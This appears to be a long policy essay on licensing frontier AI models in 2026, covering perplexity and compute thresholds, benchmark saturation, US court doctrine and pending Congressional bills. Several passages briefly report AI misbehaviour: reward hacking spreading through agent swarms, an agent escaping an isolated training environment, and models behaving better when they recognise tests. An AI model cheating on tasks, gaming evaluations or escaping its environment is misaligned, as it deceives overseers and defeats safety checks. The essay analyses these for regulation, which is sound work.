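California legislators tried to improve on the compute proxy in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. To avoid missing efficient models, an early version also covered any model likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10²⁶ operations. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, the final version dropped this test and exempted models that cost less than $100 million to train.

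In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want to limit the computing power companies use to make AI more capable. They prefer a definition that covers some harmless work to one that companies can escape by relabeling what they do. The simplest such definition would cover everything an AI company does, but it would also limit safety research.

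### The dispute over perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposes tracking a model's results instead of its inputs. He argues for comparing models by perplexity, which measures how well they predict text. Testers show a model a text it hasn't seen and record the probability it gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that came next. The average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities is the log-perplexity, also called the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

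OpenAI's proposal for "common limits" on training is an attempt to cover unknown dangers with a fixed number. Developers would agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross them until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki expects transformative new abilities when the loss on OpenAI's test falls to about 0.68–0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be and warns that "we may not be testing for them today" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

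On November 30 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman endorsed perplexity as a shared measure and proposed that developers prove their safeguards before passing each limit. But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two men didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

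Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own, but objected to using loss alone as a limit. Loss measures pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text, but not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward the model for solving problems, writing working code and behaving well.

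Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models, as Faisal reports it, shows how much this matters. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

| Model | Loss (lower means better prediction) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Another index might give different gaps, but Ivanov found a similar pattern among downloadable models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. At a fixed perplexity, their capability scores still rose 52% as fast as those of the best downloadable models. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

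Kaplan also warned that companies could make their loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any test that contains a Z, yet it could be extremely capable without ever using that letter. Auditors would easily notice this trick, but they might struggle to decide whether an unusual choice of training data was also a trick. Applying the fixed limit would then depend on their judgment.

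Kaplan also objected that a cap on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), he cited evidence that flawed training exercises had contributed to recent incidents.

Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than their exchange suggests. Pachocki had acknowledged that perplexity misses later gains, and Kaplan wants to add measures of finished models' overall capability, their ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues think even an imperfect limit would be worthwhile. A licensing law could reasonably treat a low loss as grounds for examining a model closely, but it should never approve a model just because its loss is high, as o3 shows.

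### Tests that expire

FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, became outdated in little more than a year. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest part, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

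Older tests stayed useful longer. MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, came out in 2020, when the best model scored 43.9%. By 2025 GPT-4.1 had reached 90.2%, according to Understanding AI, and companies later stopped reporting the score. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so correct answers alone can't earn a score much above 93%.

FrontierMath doesn't test for danger, but a hacking test made from a bank of difficult problems could become outdated in the same way. Suppose a July 2025 law had refused a license to any model that scored above 50% on such a test. If scores had risen as they did on FrontierMath, officials would have had to refuse the leading model by September 2026, even if its developer had found a way to make it safe. The two-year expiry date suggested earlier for criteria would have come ten months too late. An outdated danger test therefore tends to make officials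 refuse safe models, unlike an outdated compute threshold, which lets dangerous models escape review.

Even a recent trend can be a poor guide to how long a criterion will last. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A limit set 0.05 below the best current model's loss would have lasted more than two years at the old rate, but would last less than four months at the new one.

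Replacing tests is also getting harder. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded this about tests of AI research skills in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

### Dangers without a test

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* names no algorithms, and they are withholding their methods. The companies say the weaknesses don't immediately threaten the public or affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

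Cybersecurity tests usually measure whether a model can find or exploit mistakes in software, as OpenAI's browser tests of GPT-5.6 did. A model's score on these tests is a poor guide to whether it can do the mathematics needed to find a weakness in an encryption algorithm. A programmer can often patch a mistake in a browser within days, but a weakness in an encryption algorithm affects even programs that use it correctly, and repairing it may mean replacing the algorithm everywhere.

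Officials could now add a cryptography test, but publishing it in full would be dangerous if it were based on the new weaknesses, because attackers would learn which algorithm to study. Basing the test on an old, broken algorithm would make it safer to publish, but a model might then pass just by remembering the known attack.

Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (2026) describes a danger that appears only when models work together. Reward hacking means getting credit for a task by cheating. Vaid ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents, which are copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and the agents went on to cheat at new tasks. In networks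 of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Even the 60 independent trials in the earlier example would miss this, because the model works alone in each one. Tern's coordinating copies could pass for the same reason. To add a group test, officials would have to choose how many agents to connect, what they can see of each other's work and how many cheaters to plant among them. Vaid measured cheating at tasks, so officials would also have to decide how much cheating makes a model too dangerous to release.

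### Who noticed first

An official with discretion over licensing could refuse to license a model because of any of these problems, but only if she knew about it. There is little public evidence that governments were the first to know about them.

| Development | Who first noticed, as far as the public knows |
|---|---|
| Capable models trained below the 10²⁶ threshold | Anthropic |
| Loss falling about seven times faster | OpenAI |
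| Saturation of FrontierMath's hardest tier | Epoch AI |
| New weaknesses in cryptography | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Cheating that spreads between agents | Vaid |
| An agent's escape from an isolated training environment in September 2026 | OpenAI |

The table may understate what governments know. Officials have told the government's testing center not to publish its assessments, and an intelligence agency that had already found the cryptographic weaknesses would have had good reasons to keep them secret.

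Discretion alone doesn't give officials information about a model's unexpected abilities. A legislature could require developers to report those abilities, and it could attach that duty to a shall-issue license as easily as to a discretionary one. The timing of the report also matters, because Anthropic and OpenAI found the cryptographic weaknesses with models they hadn't released, and a license required only at release might not have brought the problem to officials in time.

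Once the companies told the US government about the problem, officials had the expertise to understand it, because governments have employed cryptographers for generations. The Americans briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid (The Record, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, 2026). Governments have much less experience with networks of AI agents, so an official who watched Tern's demonstration might not be able to tell dangerous coordination from ordinary teamwork.

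The hardest part is choosing a proportionate response. On December 2 the US National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to the newer standards. This addressed the weakness directly and required no licensing power. According to The New York Times, the agency also asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing such research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few companies. In their statement, the companies announced new safeguards and restrictions on access, but no pause.

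If either company had wanted to release its model before the switch was finished, a discretionary license would have let officials delay the release without waiting for a new criterion. But officials can also use that speed badly. In June the government restricted Fable within days over an ability that Anthropic said several weaker models shared.

The main advantage of discretion is therefore that officials can act sooner after learning of a danger. Suppose ten companies each submit four models a year, and changing a published criterion takes six months. Under a shall-issue license, officials who read Vaid's study in November would have to approve about 20 more models without a group test, as long as the models passed the existing tests. Under a discretionary license, officials could ask for the group test the same week.

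### Approval under deep uncertainty

The Food and Drug Administration's approval of new drugs is the best-known model for licensing a product whose risks only tests can reveal. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this "approval regulation". The regulator makes a company test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may sell it. These two powers strengthen each other, because companies test more carefully when they need approval, and the tests give the regulator evidence for its decision.

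Carpenter and Ezell argue that the drug approval system depends on conditions that AI may not meet. A drug remains the same molecule after approval, but anyone with access to a model's weights can change its behavior. Drug trials are hard to hide, while AI developers can keep many of their tests private. Doctors also know where to look for most of the harm a drug might do. For example, they can measure liver damage, estimate how often it occurs and predict what will happen to the patient.

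The economist Frank Knight used "uncertainty" for cases in which people can list the possible events but can't say how likely each one is. Carpenter and Ezell think AI also involves a deeper uncertainty, in which nobody can complete the list. Experts who try to attack a model before its release tend to test for harms that people have already imagined. Similarly, regulators' stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

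This undermines discretion as well as fixed criteria, because an official's judgment also depends on what she can imagine and what the developer shows her. She may see only some of the tests, or approve a model that someone later modifies. Models may also behave better in tests than in use, which would mislead her as easily as it would distort the results of a checklist. Pachocki expects models to become better at recognizing when they are being tested.

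Follow-up studies after approval could reveal some of what the first tests missed, but they need enforcement. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on drugs approved in 2008, whose makers had promised 85 later studies. After five years, the makers had fulfilled 26 of those promises (31%).

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI, but they think regulators could first learn from other kinds of AI rules and from better tests. They also warn officials against choosing the strictest response just because someone can imagine a terrible outcome.

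### Asking developers for a safety case

A safety case makes the developer look for dangers that aren't on any checklist. It is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Tern might claim that it can safely offer its model through its own servers. To support this, it would have to defend narrower claims, such as that the model can't help untrained people make a biological weapon, that its safeguards resist determined attackers and that Tern can detect misuse quickly. For each one, it would give evidence and explain what would prove the claim wrong.

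A checklist requires Tern to pass the listed tests, while a safety case also requires it to explain why it believes it has found the important dangers. If an official asks what happens when a thousand copies of its model work together and Tern has no answer, its safety case is incomplete. Safety cases therefore draw on the developer's knowledge, which matters because developers were the first to notice several of the recent problems.

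A legislature could require officials to approve any applicant with an adequate safety case. The license would then be shall-issue in form, but "adequate" is a standard, so much would still depend on the official's judgment. Tern could also lose out to its rival, which can afford more researchers to write and defend a safety case.

The applicant, who wants approval, also chooses the evidence. Larsen and colleagues think a promise to write a viable safety case is easier to game than a perplexity limit, because perplexity is at least a concrete number. Pachocki wants developers to agree on how experts should attack each other's safety cases before the first use of a powerful new model. Such a review might expose a weak argument, but even honest developers and critics can miss a danger that none of them has imagined. A safety case from early 2026 could easily have covered software attacks thoroughly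 without mentioning weaknesses in encryption.

### False approvals and false refusals

Officials who look beyond the criteria will stop some dangerous models and also some safe ones. Whether it is worse to stop a safe model or release a dangerous one depends on whether officials can undo their decision, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous. Releasing it brings a benefit of 100 if it is safe and does harm of 1,000 if it is dangerous, but withdrawing a dangerous model quickly would reduce the harm to 100. Waiting three months reduces the benefit of a safe model by 10.

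| Decision | Average result if nobody can undo the release | Average result if officials can quickly withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|
| Approve now | 45 | 90 |
| Wait for a study that reveals the truth | 85.5 | 85.5 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then approve | 35.5 | 80.5 |

The top left figure is 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45. Waiting for a conclusive study gives 0.95 × 90 = 85.5, because officials then refuse the dangerous model. Waiting is better when release is permanent, but immediate approval is slightly better when officials can withdraw the model. If officials learn nothing from waiting, it is worse than immediate approval in both cases.

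Studies and officials make mistakes. Suppose nobody can undo the release, and an official uses the three months to find 60% of dangerous models. She would still do more harm than good if she also refused more than about 24% of the safe ones. At that rate, if 5 of 100 models were dangerous, she would stop 3 of them and about 23 of the 95 safe ones, and the average result would be the same as approving all 100 immediately. The case for discretion therefore depends on how well officials can tell safe models from dangerous ones, and nobody has published a record of their accuracy with frontier models.

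In this kind of calculation, a large enough harm can justify almost any refusal. If the possible harm were 2 million, a 1-in-10,000 chance of it would outweigh the benefit of 100. To keep the worst case from deciding the outcome, officials would have to give evidence for the probability of the harm as well as its size. They should also consider how people would respond to the harm, as Carpenter and Ezell recommend. For example, officials might have reached the 2-million figure by assuming that nobody would replace a broken encryption algorithm for years.

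Refusals can also do permanent harm, for example by delaying a life-saving drug. But officials can usually approve a refused model later, so extra time to investigate is most valuable for downloadable models, which nobody can recall after release.

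## What do courts require of a discretionary license?

American courts allow officials wide discretion over most licenses. City officials can refuse a liquor license because they think a neighborhood has enough bars, and a judge will normally ask only whether that reason is rational. Courts are much stricter when people need a license to speak, so how much discretion officials can have over AI licenses depends partly on whether training or releasing a model counts as speech.

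### Permission to speak

A prior restraint stops speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterward. The US Constitution's First Amendment makes prior restraints very hard to justify. Courts still allow some permits, since two marches can't use the same street at once, but they limit what the licensor may consider.

In *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of Fred Shuttlesworth, a minister who had led a civil rights march without a permit. The city's ordinance let commissioners refuse a permit if they thought public welfare, decency, morals or convenience required it. The Court held that a license to speak needs "narrow, objective, and definite standards" and that a speaker may ignore a licensing law that lacks them. It reused the quoted phrase for gun permits in *Bruen*.

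*City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988) concerned an Ohio city whose mayor decided which newspapers could put racks on public property. He had to give a reason for refusing a permit, but the law didn't limit which reasons he could give. The Court ruled four to three that the newspaper could challenge this power without first applying for a permit, because a newspaper that needs the mayor's approval every year might soften its coverage of him to avoid a refusal, leaving no refusal for a court to review. The majority distinguished ordinary building permits, which have little to do with speech and are rarely used to censor it.

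Clear criteria aren't enough if a censor can simply delay. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a theater manager had shown a film without submitting it to the state's censors, who admitted they would have approved it. The Court overturned his conviction and required these safeguards:

- The censor must approve the film or go to court within a short, fixed time.
- In court, the censor must prove that the law doesn't protect the film.
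- The court must rule promptly, and until then any restraint may only preserve the existing situation.

The Court relaxed these requirements in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) for content-neutral permits, which don't depend on what the speaker says. Chicago required a permit for any park event with more than 50 people. Officials didn't have to go to court to justify a refusal, but the Court still required adequate standards that a judge could apply. Chicago's ordinance listed 13 grounds for refusal, set a deadline and required written reasons.

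The applicants in *Thomas*, who wanted to hold rallies for legalizing marijuana, also objected that the rule said officials "may" refuse a permit on the listed grounds, which let officials waive a requirement for speakers they liked. The Court agreed that such favoritism would be unconstitutional but said judges should deal with it if a pattern of favoritism appeared. That would help Tern, the small developer in the earlier examples, very little if officials granted its rival a single waiver, since one waiver would not establish a pattern.

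### Encryption code and export licenses

In the 1990s these rules reached software. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code, the version of a program that people write and read. The government treated posting the code online as an export that needed a license. Officials could refuse one if they thought the export would harm national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide or refer the application to the president, who had no deadline. An applicant could not challenge a final refusal in court.

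In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held 2–1 that this was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other. It found that officials had unlimited discretion and that the *Freedman* safeguards were missing. But it stressed that much software is not expressive, and it took no position on object code, the version a computer runs.

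The opinion is not a precedent because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it a few months later and agreed to rehear the case before more judges. The government then loosened its encryption rules, and the rehearing never took place. Other appeals courts have since held that the First Amendment covers source code, but they let the government regulate what the code does.

### Is an AI model speech?

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect courts to treat training algorithms and model weights differently. Training algorithms probably count as speech because people write them and discuss them with each other. Weights, the billions of numbers a model acquires in training, are instructions to a machine, and nobody reads them one by one. Mark and Scher compare them to object code and doubt that courts would protect them as speech.

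A developer could reply that this separation is artificial because a model's main function is to produce language, so a ban on releasing the weights also stops people from writing with them. The First Amendment protects listeners too. In 1965 the Supreme Court upheld Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda by mail, regardless of what rights its authors had. Mark and Scher accept that courts would probably protect text that people produce with a model, as an amplified form of their own speech. They are more doubtful about treating the model itself as a speaker, because speech requires an intention to communicate.

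The Supreme Court has not ruled on any of this. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

If courts did protect models as speech, how strictly they reviewed a license would depend on what it tests. A content-neutral test has to serve an important government interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. A content-based test must pass strict scrutiny, which requires it to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. A test of whether a model can take over a computer network looks content-neutral. A test that counts instructions for making biological weapons depends on what the model writes, so a court might apply strict scrutiny. That test could still survive, since the Supreme Court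 has accepted restrictions on speech to fight terrorism without proof of an imminent attack. Chinese-style tests of a model's political answers would almost certainly fail strict scrutiny.

Developers might also argue that safety tests affect harmless speech, because training a model to pass them can change its answers on other subjects. Mark and Scher advise legislators to assume that courts will strongly protect models, which is sensible because nobody can predict how they will rule.

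### Punishing a developer for its opinions

Officials may not deny a developer a license as punishment for its public statements, which are speech even if its model isn't. The clearest recent example is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over the company's refusal to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic.

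Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech substantially motivated those actions. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same anyway, not just that it could have. It failed to prove this, partly because officials had written down their motives. The day after Anthropic's chief executive criticized the government's position, the president announced the ban and called the company "radical left". In a later risk memo, the Pentagon complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

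Few officials leave so much evidence of their motives. An official who disliked Tern's founder could cite a technical concern instead, and vague licensing criteria would make that reason hard to disprove. If Tern had passed every published test, a decision against it would be much harder to justify. EFF's *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) noted that the ruling left open whether a company's choices about the use of its technology are themselves protected speech.

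### Reasons that a judge can check

Federal agencies must also follow the Administrative Procedure Act, whether or not a license affects speech. Under the act, a court can cancel a decision that is "arbitrary and capricious". The leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers v. State Farm* (1983), concerned an agency that dropped a safety requirement for cars without considering whether to require airbags. The Supreme Court said an agency goes wrong if it:

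- relies on factors that Congress didn't intend it to consider
- ignores an important part of the problem
- gives an explanation that contradicts its evidence
- reaches a conclusion too implausible to reflect expertise.

This helps Tern more under "shall approve if reasonably safe" than under "may approve if in the national interest". The second wording makes almost any factor legitimate, so a judge has less to correct.

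Judges generally review the reasons officials gave when they acted, not reasons their lawyers came up with later. In the Anthropic case, the government's whole justification was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions the company challenged. The government's lawyers abandoned the memo's main technical claim, that Anthropic had secret access to Claude after delivery. The court found the supply chain designation arbitrary and capricious.

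Courts also decide what a licensing statute means. Until 2024, they accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) ended that practice, so a judge would now decide independently whether "frontier model" includes a small model distilled from a large one. But the Supreme Court also recognized that Congress can leave a choice to an agency by using words such as "reasonable" or "appropriate". A judge would set the outer limits of "reasonably safe" and let officials choose within them. Courts have long been especially reluctant to replace an agency's judgment with their own on difficult scientific predictions.

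An agency can't create an AI license from vague powers in an old statute. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorization from Congress for rules of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher think a general AI license would be such a rule. They also doubt that the president could base one on the Defense Production Act, which exists to secure supplies for national defense rather than to keep products off the market.

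The same body of law makes fixed criteria slow to change. White House review of a major draft rule can take 90 days, public comment usually takes 30 to 60 days, and review of the final version can take another 90. Together these steps can take eight months, not counting the time to write the rule and answer the comments. Congress could exempt the licensing agency from White House review, and agencies can skip public comment in an emergency or for some military and foreign affairs matters.

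### What the government owes an applicant

The Constitution's guarantee of due process usually entitles people to notice and a chance to respond before the government takes away their property. A license can count as property, but only if its holder or applicant has a legitimate claim to it under the law. Tern has such a claim under "shall approve" once it meets the criteria, but generally not under "may approve." Applicants therefore have the weakest right to a hearing under a discretionary standard, where they most need one. The Supreme Court has never settled whether someone still applying for a benefit can have this kind of claim, though many lower courts accept that they can.

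An existing license has more protection. Federal agencies must normally warn a license holder in writing and give it a chance to comply before they revoke its license, unless the misconduct was willful or public safety requires faster action. A developer that applies for renewal on time can keep its old license until the agency decides. An AI law could change these defaults, which matter if officials need to stop a dangerous model quickly.

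Due process also protects a company's freedom to do business when the government publicly labels it untrustworthy. The court in California ruled that officials should have heard Anthropic's side before acting, because they had shown no urgency that would justify skipping this step.

### When officials cite national security

Judges are more willing to defer when officials cite national security, though they don't always do so. On September 25, 2026, the District of Columbia Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a separate Pentagon decision to exclude Claude from its supply chain under a different procurement law. The court ruled two to one that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

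The same court had refused in April to suspend that decision while the case continued. In an opinion quoted by SupplyChainBrain, it weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the supply of military AI during a war. These two decisions concern the government as a customer, and a customer has more freedom to choose its suppliers than a licensor has to keep a product off the market. The California court thought the actions before it went far beyond a customer's choice, partly because they barred defense contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. The courts reviewed different measures, but they also took very different views of the same dispute.

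Courts have even less power to review export controls. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, including that act's provisions for judicial review. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution, but Cremean found that such claims rarely succeed. FedEx, for example, objected to fines for carrying restricted goods in packages that it couldn't realistically check. The courts asked only whether the rules were rationally related to a legitimate interest, and FedEx lost in 2020 and again on appeal in 2022. Anthropic would have faced similar obstacles if it had sued over the June controls on Fable and Mythos.

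Companies keep some protections even when the government relies on secret evidence. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the District of Columbia Circuit considered a presidential order that forced a Chinese-owned company to sell wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. The court could not review the president's security judgment, but it held that the company should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it.

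The voluntary process in Executive Order 14409 is harder to challenge in court because the order creates no enforceable rights. A developer could not sue just because officials kept its model for longer than 30 days. It could still sue if officials violated a statute or the Constitution, since an executive order can't cancel rights that come from either. An informal request is also hard to challenge because courts usually review only an agency's final decisions. The Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies in order to suppress speech. If OpenAI had refused the request to limit GPT-5.6's release, it might have relied on that ruling, but it would have had to show both that officials coerced it and that they did so to suppress speech.

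### Can an AI licensor be independent?

Smith listed an independent commission among the bodies that could license AI, and the Blumenthal–Hawley framework also proposed an independent body. Congress had long protected such commissions by letting the president fire their members only for reasons such as neglect or misconduct. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down that protection for the Federal Trade Commission and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case on which such commissions relied.

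The ruling's reasoning almost certainly applies to AI licensing, though the Court didn't mention it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) quotes the Court as treating an agency's execution of a law "against private parties" as executive power. An agency that refuses licenses to companies is executing a law against private parties. On the same day, the Court upheld removal protection for Federal Reserve governors, but because of the central bank's distinct history, which a new AI commission would not share.

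A president could therefore fire AI commissioners who refused to approve a friend's model. Congress can still require Senate confirmation, a quorum, or the votes of more than a bare majority. For example, it could require four votes to refuse a license on a five-member commission with three members from the president's party. The law would have to require four votes no matter how many members were in office, because the president could fire the two members from outside his party, as he fired the Federal Trade Commission's two Democrats. But an incomplete commission might then be unable to stop a dangerous model.

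### Clauses that would survive

This table compares possible clauses in a federal AI license. The outcomes are predictions, since no American court has ruled on such a license.

| Clause | Likely result in court |
|---|---|
| Officials "may refuse in the public interest" | Invalid if the license controls speech; otherwise probably valid and hard to challenge |
| Officials "shall approve" unless they find a listed danger, with written evidence | Safest wording, especially if the dangers concern what a model can do rather than its opinions |
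| Officials may take as long as they need | Very risky if the license controls speech; otherwise a court could order a decision after unreasonable delay |
| Officials may rely on classified evidence but must share an unclassified summary | Probably valid |
| No court may review a refusal | Invalid if the license controls speech; otherwise courts would probably still hear constitutional claims |
| The president may remove commissioners only for misconduct | Probably invalid after *Slaughter* |

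The safest license would also put the burden of proof on the government and give applicants a quick route to court. Those safeguards would satisfy *Freedman*, which would apply if judges found the tests content-based. Even then, judges would mostly defer to officials on whether the evidence showed a danger, particularly one to national security.

A license can pass all of these legal tests and still be bad policy, because courts check whether officials had the power to decide and gave adequate reasons, not whether Congress chose criteria that measure the danger. A compute threshold, for example, is precise, neutral and easy for a judge to review, even if capable models fall below it and need no license.

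## How can a license combine fixed criteria with judgment?

In early December 2026, members of Congress were working on three bills that combine published requirements for frontier AI with a power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on December 3. The same week, Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had revised the FRONTIER Act, whose July version she wrote with Republican Jay Obernolte.

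All three bills would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None would override stronger state laws, although a Senate draft that Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September would have done so. The bills differ mainly in who tests a model and what has to happen before its release:

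| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main control over release** | The regulator must approve the model first | The model must meet government safety standards | Outside assessment, with no binding federal safety standards |
| **Who tests** | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent verification organizations |
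| **How officials stop a model** | They withhold approval | The Commerce Secretary blocks it as unacceptably dangerous | They use a power to block dangerous models |
| **If officials do nothing** | The company can't release the model | The company can release a model that meets the standards | The company can release the model |

The last row matters most to a small company like Tern. Under MONITOR, officials could stop its model just by being slow. Under the other two bills, they would have to act to stop it, so Tern would at least have a decision to challenge. Tern's protection under MONITOR would depend on whether the regulator must approve a model that passes, how long the regulator may take to decide, and whether Tern could get written reasons and an appeal. Hashim and colleagues don't cover these points in their comparison. They think MONITOR would in effect formalize the Trump administration's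 current approach.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs' office, promises due process and would allow emergency powers only for a "serious and immediate danger". But SAFE would also let CAISI, the government's testing center, limit how fast companies' models improve. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use this power to ban fully automated AI research. Setting a limit on the speed of improvement takes much more judgment than deciding whether one model is safe.

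Timing is another problem. The Secretary would get SAFE's emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. Until then, officials could block models without the published standards meant to guide their decisions. The delay is also longer than FrontierMath's hardest tier lasted as a difficult test for AI models.

Congress is unlikely to pass any of these bills before its term ends on January 3, 2027, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Because the details will probably change, this section considers the mechanisms a legislature could use separately from the bills.

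### Listing the grounds for refusal

A closed list of grounds lets officials use their judgment, but only about the dangers on the list. Anthropic gave members of Congress a draft bill of this kind. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. The Commerce Department would also have to ask a judge for the block, according to Neely's *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (2026).

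This would protect Tern from an official who disliked its founder or wanted to help its well-connected rival. Critics thought it would also protect dangerous models. Hashim wrote that the draft arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today (*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, 2026). Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

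Two events of 2026 show how requiring an "imminent" risk could keep officials from blocking a model. Officials never publicly showed that Fable posed an imminent billion-dollar risk, so they would probably have failed to get a court order against it in June. The weaknesses in cryptography are a harder case. A model that can find them might help someone do far more than $1 billion in damage, but neither the companies nor Britain's cybersecurity agency saw an immediate threat. A judge could reasonably conclude that the risk wasn't imminent and let the company release the model.

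The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the July version of Trahan's bill, defines catastrophic risk with the same two numbers but counts only harm from a single incident. If a model helped criminals steal $2 million from each of 1,000 companies, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single theft would reach the threshold.

Officials can still abuse a closed list by stretching one of its grounds, for example by treating any help with hacking as a cyberattack. Incumbents can lobby to leave out the dangers their own models pose. A legislature could add a final ground for "any other danger of similar size". This would cover unforeseen dangers, but it would also restore some of the discretion the list removed, so officials should need stronger evidence to use it.

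### An override that runs out

An override power lets an official block or suspend a model that has met the ordinary criteria. It doesn't have to be part of a license. Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that a House bill in July would have let the government shut down or restrict risky models.

The main choice is whether officials must go to court before they act or afterward. Anthropic's draft requires a court order first, as did an early version of the Obernolte–Trahan bill. Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article supporting the bill, explains that a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block a model after a verifier found it too dangerous. Going to court first makes favoritism harder, but a company might release the model while the lawyers are preparing the case.

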